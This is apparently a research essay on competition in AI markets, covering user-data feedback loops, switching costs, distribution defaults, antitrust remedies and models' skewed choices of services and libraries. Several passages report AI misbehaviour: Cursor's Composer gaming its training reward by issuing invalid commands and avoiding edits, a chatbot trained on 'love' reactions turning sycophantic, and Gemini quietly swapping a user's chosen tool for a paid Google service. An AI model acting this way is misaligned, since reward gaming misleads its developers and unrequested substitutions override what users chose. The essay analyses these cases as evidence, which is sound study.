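Some use never becomes training data. Business contracts often forbid a supplier from training on a customer's material, so the highest-paying customers may contribute the least data. Developers also discard logs that contain private or unsafe material.

Usage logs can be misleading. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab to accept a suggestion within ten seconds. It therefore records a rejection even when someone spends twelve seconds reading a long suggestion and then accepts it.

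Reactions to conversation are harder still to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. One sign Meta used to judge satisfaction was whether a user wrote again within ten minutes, but users also write again to correct a mistake. Meta found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so it relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long randomised tests, and one of them raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4 percent. Because Meta combined both kinds of data, the tests don't show how much users' reactions contributed.

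A user's written complaint contains more information than a click, but researchers disagree about how valuable it is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of complaints improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspect that faulty evaluation hides the benefit. They had models revise poor answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. When only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one,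 so a developer who trusted the judge could discard useful data.

The comparison somewhat favours feedback, because success meant dealing with the complaint, which only one version had access to. On real conversations, the automated test also agreed poorly with human annotators. Fixing one answer is also easier than training a model to do better for the next user. Only 48 percent of the complaints contained a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, may be useful only to the user who asked.

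Training can also reward a model for pleasing people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test in which users were randomly given one of three versions of a chatbot, and each version received at least a million prompts. Users left more "love" reactions the more heavily training favoured answers likely to receive them. The chatbot's tone also became bubblier, and the version trained most heavily for these reactions began to end conversations unnecessarily.

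Composer also learned to exploit loopholes. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in simulated tests, because real users are trying to get something done. This argument is more convincing for programming than for conversation, where a flattered user may have no reason to complain.

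Delayed feedback could become a bigger problem as AI agents take on longer jobs. Users usually react to Composer's edits within an hour. An agent that works alone for several hours gets fewer reactions, though each one is to a finished piece of work and may be more informative.

Even a real improvement may not bring in more users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid Google users to try Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. These people noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's market share among them fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or considerably larger than the estimate.

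### Hagiu and Wright's model

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) examines how much protection a company gets from having more user data than its rivals. In the paper's model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period. A product is worth *s* + *f*(*N*) to a customer, where *s* is its value without user data and *f*(*N*) is the value added by learning from *N* earlier periods of use. In the basic model, the firm with the better offer wins the whole market.

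The entrant wins if its standalone value exceeds the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [*f*_I(*N*_I + *j*) − *f*_E(*N*_E + *j*)].

The sum runs over all future periods, *j* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. I and E stand for the incumbent and the entrant. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, makes later periods count for less. Δ is the average future value of the incumbent's learning minus that of the entrant's learning, assuming in each case that the firm wins every period.

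The table below uses invented numbers. The incumbent has finished learning, which adds 10 to its product's value. The entrant has no user data, and δ is 0.9.

| How the entrant learns | Average future value of its learning | Extra standalone value it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 per period for ten periods | 5.86 | 4.14 |
| Gains 5 per period for two periods | 8.55 | 1.45 |
| Gains 1.8 per period for ten periods | 10.55 | None |

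In the first two cases, learning eventually adds 10 for both the entrant and the incumbent. The incumbent is much safer in the first case because the learning curve keeps rising for ten periods, so the entrant needs that long to catch up. In the second, the curve is steep at first but soon flattens, so most of the incumbent's lead disappears quickly. In the third, the entrant has a better algorithm that gets more out of each customer's data. It can start with no data and still win by selling below cost until its product improves.

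That strategy requires money and a price that can be cut. If both products are free, customers who can switch freely compare only what the products offer today, and the entrant needs an extra standalone value of 10 in all three cases. The data advantage can therefore last longer for a free search engine or chatbot than for a paid product.

Real learning curves differ between products. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, note that a smart thermostat quickly learns when its owner wants heating, which helps explain why Nest, the first maker of such thermostats, soon faced strong competition. A driverless car needs far more data to learn to handle dust storms, because they are rare. The last small gains in a driverless car's accuracy may also be the most valuable, since they can make the car safe enough to sell.

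So far, each firm has learned from all its customers and improved the product for everyone, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. In within-user learning, *N* is the number of times a firm has served one customer. An assistant that has learned a lawyer's writing style and habits may be worth 10 more to her than a rival she has never used. She loses that 10 if she switches, and this switching cost grows the longer she uses the assistant. A lawyer choosing her first assistant has no history with either company, so the leader has no advantage in winning her business.

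In the model, customers foresee that they will become tied to a product, so firms must offer them better terms at the start. A winning firm therefore earns less from within-user learning than from the same amount of across-user learning. This difference disappears if customers don't look ahead.

The two kinds of learning together can create a network effect. A new user knows she will become attached to whichever product she chooses, and that it will improve more if other people choose it too. She therefore wants the product she expects them to choose, even if both are free. Everyone may then choose the worse product because they expect others to. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to cause lock-in. Without this coordination problem, the firm that creates the most value over time wins in their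 basic model, so a lasting data advantage need not be harmful.

### Experiments with search data

Search engines provide the most direct measurements of a learning curve. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using 12 amounts of user data, from 0.1 to 100 percent of what it had. People rated the results for 493 of these queries on a seven-point scale without knowing which search engine had produced them.

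For popular queries, Cliqz's search results were about as good as Google's, and they stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20 percent of its data. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all of its data. Rare queries made up 74 percent of searches, so a new search engine can't ignore them. Cliqz had too little data to show whether more would have made its results for rare queries as good as Google's.

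Allcott and colleagues estimated the effect for Bing, a much larger search engine. They followed 43,991 new search terms for a year and measured how often people clicked the top result as Bing gathered more data on each term. Each doubling of the data raised the click rate by roughly the same amount. They predicted that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent and leave its market share almost unchanged. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that new terms behave like established ones.

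These results are compatible because the two search engines were at different points on the curve. Google has about eight times Bing's share of desktop searches in the United States, or three doublings, so each doubling would add about 0.4 percentage points to Bing's click rate. A search engine with a thousandth of Google's data would be ten doublings behind, and its click rate would be about 4 points lower if the same curve applied. Having less data can therefore be a serious problem for a tiny entrant even when it makes little difference between two large companies.

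A 1 percent increase in data would raise Bing's click rate by only about 0.03 percent. Even if a 1 percent higher click rate led to 1 percent more use, the strength of this loop would be far below 1. The loop couldn't sustain growth by itself, though it could add a little to the loops that run through money.

The results may not carry over to language models. A search engine can do badly on a rare query because few people have searched for it, but a language model can often answer a new question using what it learned from other text. User data might matter more for long tasks, where success depends on what a particular person wanted and there may be little public text to learn from.

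### Whether user data keeps rivals out

The argument that using a system helps to improve it concerns future data as well as data already collected. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) uses Google's search monopoly to argue that market power increasingly comes from controlling how new data is generated and who gets access to it. A rival that bought a copy of the existing logs would still fall behind if it had no users to generate new data.

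According to Klein and colleagues' summary, Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller argue that if user data makes innovation cheaper, a dominant firm can copy a small rival's improvement for less than the rival paid to develop it. Investors foresee this and don't fund the rival, so the dominant firm has less reason to innovate too. The European Union's Digital Markets Act gives competing search engines the right to request search data from the dominant ones. Hagiu and Wright warn that data sharing can harm consumers, because an entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to offer low prices now.

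The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) replies that few studies have examined data network effects and that there is little evidence for them. It also objects that if using data to build better products counts as a barrier to entry, so could almost any improvement by an established company. The search experiments fill part of this evidence gap by showing that user data improves quality, but the estimates for Bing give little support to the claim that data alone explains Google's dominance.

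The history of chatbots also suggests that a company can enter the market without user data. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google had far more data about what people searched for, but that data contained few conversations with an AI assistant. The founder of x.ai, which made an AI scheduling assistant, had earlier said that Google, despite all its emails and calendars, had no data on how people negotiate a meeting with an AI agent.

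According to Sequoia Capital, Cursor built Composer on an open-source model and then specialised it around real use of Cursor's editor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports tests in which the later Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Composer 2.5 also outperformed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when those models ran at lower settings. Cursor therefore became competitive without training a model from scratch. It did have a large supply of user data, but the tests don't show how much that data contributed.

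Programmers can use Claude and GPT models inside the code editor Cursor. The company that runs Cursor is well placed to see which edits they keep, while the maker of the underlying model may see only the requests and the model's answers. Use of a model can therefore strengthen a company that competes with the model's maker.

### How the advantage leaks to rivals

A company without many users can buy data instead of collecting it from them. It can pay people to judge answers, as Meta did, or buy recordings of the activity it wants a model to learn. Hagiu and Wright cite VAAK, a Japanese start-up that obtained 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train software that detects shoplifting. Other start-ups could get similar footage fairly easily, so the purchase gave VAAK little lasting protection from competitors.

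Better algorithms can also make user data less valuable. Speech-recognition software used to improve as it learned its owner's voice, which made it harder for the owner to switch products. Newer systems, trained on existing collections of speech, need little or no adjustment to a new speaker. Switching became much easier, and many companies entered the market.

Synthetic data, which computers generate, works especially well for programming. A developer can create a simulated coding project, let a model attempt a task and run tests to check the answer. Jackson and colleagues consider this method very successful, but they find people much harder to simulate than computers. Synthetic feedback from AI judges may also be least reliable on the problems where a model most needs help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model picked the corrected answer 88 percent of the time on problems it could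 fix unaided, but only 72 percent of the time on problems it needed feedback to fix.

A rival can also train its model on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. It sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. At GPT-5.6 Terra's price of $12 per million written tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $12,000, plus a smaller charge for the questions. The rival gets some of the benefit of the leader's user data without seeing the data. Revenue that Anthropic traces to customers breaking its terms suggests the practice could be substantial.

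Search companies copied one another's outputs before chatbots existed. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen with a small Chinese search engine that used the market leader's suggestions to help produce its own. Removing access to the leader's suggestions reduced clicks on the small engine's suggestions by 4.6 percent. Cliqz obtained data more directly, through browser software that anonymously recorded its users' searches and clicks on any search engine, including Google.

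A competitor that uses distillation to copy the leader's model has to wait until the leader releases it and must know which questions to ask. The competitor also doesn't learn which answers users rejected or what the leader's product has learned about each customer. Distillation therefore reduces the leader's advantage from across-user learning more than it reduces the switching cost from within-user learning.

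### What leading companies don't disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish figures that would show how much their leading models gain from user data. In a good test, similar to the Cliqz experiment, a company would train copies of the same model on 1, 10 and 100 percent of its user data and compare how well they performed for new users. It would also need to report how much of that data came from paid annotators, because they can produce similar training signals for a company without a large customer base.

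The available evidence suggests that user data is one source of progress, and perhaps not the main one. Kaplan attributes most recent gains to better algorithms, and much reinforcement learning can use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Logs may still help indirectly, because developers can learn from them which tasks people attempt and where models fail. Meta, for instance, used its logs to match its training examples to what users were trying to do. A company could benefit from its users in this way even if it never trained a model on their conversations.

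## Switching costs, defaults and control of distribution

A rival whose model matches the leader's still has to persuade people to use its own. A business that has built a product around one model must spend money to switch to another, and many people use whichever assistant comes with their phone, office software or messaging app. Both obstacles protect a company that already has customers, even after its model stops being the best.

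### What it costs to replace a model

Suppose a software company's assistant answers a million customer questions a year. It runs on a model from supplier A at 60 cents a question, or $600,000 a year. The table lists the steps the company would have to take to move to supplier B, with invented costs.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions that engineers tuned for A's model | $20,000 |
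| Build and run new tests of the answers | $40,000 |
| Review B's security and privacy terms | $25,000 |
| Retrain staff who know where A's model tends to fail | $15,000 |
| Move stored memory, such as notes on each customer's earlier problems | $12,000 |
| Reconnect tools, such as the billing system and order database | $28,000 |
| Write off the unused part of a spending commitment to A | $40,000 |
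| Total | $180,000 |

If the two models are equally good, the discount B must offer depends on how long B will stay cheaper. If A needs a year to match B's price, B must be 30 percent cheaper to cover the $180,000 cost of switching, because the company spends $600,000 a year on A's model. If A needs two years, 15 percent is enough, ignoring interest. If A will catch up within three months, the company should stay even if B's model is free, since three months of A's model costs only $150,000.

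B can also win by being better, because a small gain in quality can be worth as much as a large discount when mistakes are expensive. Suppose each question the assistant can't answer costs $6 for an employee to handle, and answering one more percentage point of questions saves $60,000 a year. To win at the same price, B must answer three points more for a year, such as 83 percent instead of 80.

Rapid progress often gives customers a reason to switch suppliers, but that reason may not last long. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, so a customer can often get a similar improvement by waiting for its current supplier's next model. Moving to that model also costs less than switching suppliers. If the company only has to redo its instructions and tests, it spends $60,000, and A's upgrade needs to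 be worth only 10 percent of the annual bill. Switching costs therefore do much more to keep customers with a supplier than to keep them on any one version of its model. Over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

Committed spending can outweigh everything else in the table. Suppose the contract with A has a year left and a minimum payment of $480,000. The company owes that sum whether or not it uses A's model, so a free model from B would save only $120,000, less than the $140,000 cost of the other six tasks. Until the contract is closer to its end, B can win the customer only by paying some of the cost of moving.

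Anthropic has increasingly tried to sign business customers to contracts of this kind, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). The contracts last several years and can't be cancelled. Customers get cheaper tokens in return for committing to a fixed minimum. So far such contracts cover little of the business. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for the previous three months.

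Customers can depend heavily on a supplier without a long contract. The software company Zapier polled 500 American executives and found that 47 percent of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier cut off service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. But the poll asked about a sudden loss of service, and a business that couldn't cope with that might still be able to switch suppliers within a month if it had time to plan.

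### Economies of scale and scope

A supplier with many customers can also have lower average costs than a newcomer. Economies of scale exist when the average cost of a product falls as a company sells more of it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, lasts a year and costs $50 per customer to run. The average cost is $60 with 100 million customers but $150 with 10 million, so the smaller company must charge two and a half times as much to break even.

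Economies of scope exist when one company can make several products for less than separate companies could. The same AI model, for example, can check code and plan a holiday. If a specialised model for each job would cost $1 billion, the two would cost $2 billion. A general model that cost $1 billion, plus $50 million to adapt it to each job, would save $900 million.

The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that these economies could tip the market towards one seller (a monopoly) or a few (an oligopoly). They are most concerned that the cost of a leading model has been rising very fast. Suppose developers' income, after the cost of serving customers, is enough to pay for 12 leading models. If the cost of a model triples each year while that income doubles, the market can support eight models after one year, five after two years and three after three years.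 If income quadruples each year instead, it can support 16 after one year.

Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. Anthropic's revenue has so far grown much faster than its compute spending, which suggests that profits are rising faster. However, Anthropic is one very successful company, and some of its new revenue may be revenue that rivals lost.

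Korinek and Vipra's second reason for concern is the history of digital platforms. Many of those markets had an early leader, then years of fierce competition and heavy losses, and finally a shake-out that left one or a few companies. Korinek and Vipra attribute this pattern to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and user inertia. They consider network effects much weaker for AI models and don't think user data is the main source of better quality. But they expect inertia to make customers much harder to win, and say the research loop could let the leader pull further ahead.

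The paper also reports strong evidence of competition. An early draft, from September 2023, described a market that OpenAI led by a wide margin with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons on the leaderboard now called LM Arena, OpenAI's top model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's and a 58 percent chance of beating Anthropic's. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought prices barely covered running costs.

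In what economists call Bertrand competition, companies with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more customer. This no longer describes Anthropic, whose revenue is now several times its cost of serving customers. Switching costs could explain that margin, but so could scarce compute, because a company can't win all of a rival's customers by cutting its price if it doesn't have the machines to serve them.

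Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, are less worried that the AI market will tip toward one dominant firm. They argue that search engines and social networks came to dominate through network effects, data feedback and prices of zero, which no entrant could undercut. In their view, AI services mostly lack all three. They also point out that OpenAI overtook Google, which had seemed the clear leader in AI during the 2010s.

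Asoni and colleagues' argument about prices has since weakened for consumers, because OpenAI now has an ad-supported free tier. It also doesn't answer Korinek and Vipra's point about the rising cost of leading models. Asoni and colleagues do note that investors were still willing to back new AI companies at valuations in the tens of billions of dollars, so high costs had not closed the market by mid-2025. Three of the four had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition issues in AI, and Farronato later joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

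### Selling through the cloud

A business that already rents computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add Claude to the same bill. The cloud provider collects the payment, deducts its fee and sends Anthropic what remains. Such sales rose from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

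A customer who buys Claude through its existing cloud provider may not need to approve a new supplier or set up a new payment arrangement, which makes it easier to start. Anthropic also benefits from the cloud companies' large sales forces. This distribution can raise the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability, because a better Claude quickly reaches many businesses that can buy it with little effort.

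The cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's sales through them in 2025, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Their share may have risen since. In the first half of 2026, these sales came to about $7.8 billion, and Anthropic's fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase alone equals about 35 cents per dollar of cloud sales, although the partners include companies other than the three cloud providers.

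If serving a customer costs 15 cents per dollar of sales, Anthropic keeps 85 cents from a direct sale. From a cloud sale, it keeps 69 cents after a 16-cent fee or 50 cents after a 35-cent fee. At the lower fee, selling through the cloud is worthwhile unless more than 81 percent of cloud customers would otherwise have bought directly. At the higher fee, the limit is 59 percent. Anthropic probably gains from the arrangement, but it also pays companies that are building competing models.

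Those companies can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms. Anthropic warned investors that the companies might favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A cloud company could do this while still selling Claude, for example by listing its own model first or giving new customers credits to spend on it. Anthropic might then lose customers even if Claude were better, and selling to those customers directly would take time and more sales staff.

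### Why defaults win users

Google and Microsoft have also built AI into office software such as Gmail and Microsoft Office. An employee can use the built-in assistant without copying text into another program, and her employer may already be paying for the package. If the assistant costs nothing extra, a separate one at $20 a month is worth buying only if its advantages are worth at least $20 a month. A better model can easily fall short of that if the built-in one is good enough for most letters and spreadsheets.

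A default is the option people get unless they choose another. Suppose 100 people buy phones with assistant X already installed, and 60 of them never try anything else. If 30 of the other 40 switch to a better assistant, Y, X still has 70 percent of the users. People who stay with X may be sensible, because they can't know whether Y is better without spending time trying it. In the Bing experiment described earlier, few users left when search results got worse, even though people noticed, which suggests that inertia can be strong.

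Defaults can also reinforce a company's lead when they are for sale. Suppose a default position on a phone would bring 50 million extra users. A company that makes $40 of profit per user can pay up to $2 billion for the position, while a rival that makes $20 can pay only $1 billion. The more profitable company can win with a worse product, and the extra users may help it earn more per user and bid more next time.

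Sharma notes in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (2026) that the judge in the US case over Google's search monopoly accepted that no rival could outbid Google for such contracts. Google also gained an important position in AI when Apple signed a multi-year deal, shortly after the final judgment in that case, to build Google's Gemini into its voice assistant, Siri. Sharma regards the deal partly as a sign of Google's lead in AI, so it isn't clear evidence that distribution can beat quality.

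ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months without being the default on any phone. But it was then unlike anything most people had used, so they had a good reason to seek it out. As assistants become more alike, fewer people have a reason to look beyond the default. Fierce competition in model quality could therefore make control of distribution more important.

### What makes it easier to leave

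Engineers can reduce switching costs with a common programming interface, which lets different models receive requests and return answers in the same format. Changing models may then require only a new web address and model name. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's argument, recommends common interfaces for this reason. But two models can respond very differently to the same request, so a business still has to test its instructions on the new model.

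A routing service goes further by sending each request to one of several models. Suppose 70 percent of the questions in the earlier example are easy enough for a model that costs 10 cents per question, while the rest need the 60-cent model. The average cost falls from 60 cents to 25. With a router, a new model can start with a few types of question instead of replacing the old one completely. The router's operator also gains some control over distribution, because many customers may keep the default settings.

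Businesses can also keep several suppliers ready. In the example, the company could spend $113,000 in advance to write the instructions, run the tests, review the security terms and connect the tools for B. Moving the rest of its work to B would then cost only $67,000. To recover that cost within a year, the company would need B's price to be 11 percent lower, instead of 30 percent. Without the spending commitment to A, 4.5 percent would be enough.

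The company still pays the $113,000, so a second supplier is most useful to a business that expects to move work often or can't tolerate an interruption. A company with two suppliers may also lose a discount for committing its spending to one. But it can credibly threaten to leave, which should help it negotiate a lower price even if it never moves.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams prepared to lose any model or supplier barely noticed the interruption, while everyone else had to scramble. This is one executive's impression, but it is what one would expect given the switching costs.

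Consumers have fewer of these options. Someone who pays $20 a month for one assistant must pay a second fee to try another properly, even if she rarely uses it. Korinek and Vipra suggest services that offer several companies' models for a single flat fee. This would remove the second fee, but the other assistants would lack the information the first has stored about her unless she could transfer it.

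### Google's search monopoly

The main American case on defaults began with search, but it now affects AI companies. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The US Department of Justice asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he declined. His remedies, which took effect on 3 February 2026, target several parts of the search engine's feedback loop.

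| Remedy | Link it is meant to weaken |
|---|---|
| Limits default contracts to one year | From today's default position to tomorrow's |
| Bans exclusive contracts and the tying of Google's services to one another | From one popular Google service to the use of another |
| Makes Google share its web index and data on searches and clicks | From greater use to better results |
| Makes Google license its search results and text advertisements to rivals | From a rival's small size to its poor results |

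Google may still pay to be the default for both search and AI services, so Sharma expects the limits on contracts to achieve little. He is more hopeful about the sharing of data and results. Rivals can use Google's results for at most 40 percent of queries in the first year, and that percentage is meant to fall over five years while they build their own systems.

The earlier evidence on search data suggests that this could help a tiny search engine answer rare queries but would do little for Bing. If so, weakening the data link won't make up for leaving the link from payments to defaults largely intact.

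The Justice Department and a group of states have asked the appeals court to consider banning Google's payments for default placement (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026). The states argued in October that without a ban, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026).

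Google wants the court to overturn the whole ruling. It argues that Apple chose the best search engine and that nobody has shown users would have chosen a rival without the contracts. It also wants to keep AI companies such as OpenAI from receiving the shared data, arguing that they are already succeeding without it (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026).

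The remedies have been slow to take effect. By late May, Google had not had to share any data, because the technical committee overseeing the remedies had not settled the licence terms, privacy safeguards and rules on who qualifies. In October, Google complained to the trial court that the government was demanding more than the judge had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

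In November, the committee told the court that AI companies could feasibly receive Google's search results under a licence that blocks "grounding", which means giving a model search results to base its answers on, as Koenig reported in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026). An AI company might then be able to show Google's results to its users but not use them to improve its chatbot's answers, which would make the remedy much less useful to it. The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

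### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

European regulators have acted over which AI assistants people can use inside WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to bar general-purpose AI assistants other than its own from January 2026. Other businesses could still use AI on WhatsApp for tasks such as customer service. Because WhatsApp has more than three billion users, regulators feared that Meta AI would gain an advantage unrelated to its quality.

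Italy was the first to act, opening an investigation into Meta in July 2025, before the new terms, and imposing interim measures that December. The European Commission therefore left Italy out of the charges it sent Meta in February 2026, according to StartupCafe's *Comisia Europeană transmite Meta (Facebook) că trebuie să permită AI-urile terțe*.

In March, Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission considered that the fee had the same effect as a ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, as Chan reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. If it disobeys the order, it faces fines of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue. The Commission published its full reasoning in October, while its investigation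 continued.

The Commission rarely issues such orders before finishing a case. To do so, it must show an apparent breach of the law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that the Commission can also prove abuse more easily when a dominant company withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start. This may help the rivals that were already on WhatsApp, but it could encourage other companies to keep their platforms closed from the beginning.

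Meta replied that people can find AI assistants through app stores, websites and their devices, so WhatsApp is not a key route to customers, according to AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*. It also objected that the order gives some of the world's largest companies free use of a service that other businesses pay for. The first point is fairly convincing for OpenAI, which became very large without relying on WhatsApp, but less so for a small company that can't afford to advertise its own app to millions of people.

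The European Commission rejected Meta's claim that rival AI assistants don't need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. But the order only requires Meta to let them onto WhatsApp. Meta AI keeps its advantage because it is still built into the app, where users see it without looking for an assistant.

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the ties between cloud companies and AI developers, and it published a staff report a year later. Korinek and Vipra suggest rules, like those for electricity companies, that would stop a platform from favouring its own products. Such a rule for cloud marketplaces would address Anthropic's fear that Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give a competing model a better price or position, but it might not lower the fees Anthropic pays them.

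## How AI outputs and AI agents influence what gets adopted

A model's answers can also set defaults. If someone asks an AI model to build a website but doesn't name a cloud service, the model has to pick one, and the company it picks may gain a customer. A model's behaviour can also affect its own use, for instance if users like its manner so much that they object when its maker replaces it. In principle, an AI agent with a budget could even pay for its own computing power.

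These effects can have different causes. Suppose Google's Gemini recommends Google's cloud. This could be statistical bias, if Gemini learned from code in which Google's cloud was common. It could be unintended selection, if Google kept the version of Gemini that customers liked best and that version happened to recommend Google's cloud more often. Or Gemini could be deliberately pursuing influence, if it made the recommendation because it expected this to increase its own use or power. Google could also train Gemini to promote its products, but then the intention would be Google's. Better training data would reduce a statistical bias but might not stop a model from pursuing influence.

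### Which services and tools models choose

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on 17,014 programming prompts covering 30 kinds of job, such as sending email and recognising speech. When the models wrote new code, their choices of provider were highly concentrated, with a median Gini index of 0.80. This index is 0 if a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 if it uses only one. With ten providers, for example, a score of 0.8 could mean that a model used two of them equally and the others never. For speech recognition, 98.6 percent of the answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service.

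There is some evidence that models favour their own maker's services, but commercial ties explain the overall pattern poorly. Of 15 kinds of job for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer a service, Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google's in eight, and Google's own code examples may have influenced it. Most of the other models preferred Amazon's. But Meta's Llama 3.1 also leaned towards Google's, and OpenAI's models rarely chose those of Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner.

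Market share doesn't fully explain which cloud providers the models chose. Amazon had about 32 percent of the cloud market and Microsoft 23 percent, yet the models used Amazon in more than 30 percent of their cloud-hosting code and Microsoft in only 2 percent. If half of all new cloud customers followed the models and the other half chose in line with market shares, Microsoft would win 12.5 percent of new customers instead of 23, so an unintended bias could shift a lot of revenue.

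The models also replaced services that users had already chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use a paid Google service. Across 571,057 answers to requests that included existing code, the models changed the provider 2 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 1.4 percent for Llama and DeepSeek to 3.9 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a small study, 87 percent of participants did not notice such a change.

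On a set of prompts that included many known to trigger replacements, telling the models to keep the named service cut the average replacement rate from 30 to 10 percent. Asking them instead to be fair and objective raised it to 44 percent.

Models also favour established programming libraries (packages of ready-made code). *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on 525 small tasks and several larger projects. It compared popular libraries with alternatives quickly gaining followers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

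| Job | Established library | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Working with tables of data | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, none |
| Drawing charts | Matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |
| Starting a web server | Flask, 88% of answers | FastAPI, 9% of answers |
| Spreading work over many computers | Dask, 52% of answers | Ray, 16% of answers |

A popular library is often a sensible choice, because it has had more testing and more programmers know it. The models' choices of programming language are harder to defend. Twist and colleagues tested models on five projects that needed high speed or close control of memory, for which Python is a poor fit. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for such work.

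When Twist and colleagues asked the same models to rank languages for these projects, the top recommendation matched the language the models used in only 7 of the 40 cases. This suggests that the models wrote Python largely because of statistical bias rather than a deliberate attempt to promote it, since a model trying to promote Python would presumably also recommend it.

Favouritism is harder to establish when a model ranks answers or judges work. If a model picks its own answer in 60 percent of comparisons, its answer may be better 60 percent of the time. A fair test needs a separate standard of quality, such as whether a program runs correctly. If the model's answers win only half of the comparisons by that standard, the extra 10 percentage points are bias. This bias could affect adoption because developers use AI judges to choose training examples and compare models. A judge that favours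 its own style could pass that style on to later models.

### How a default choice becomes training data

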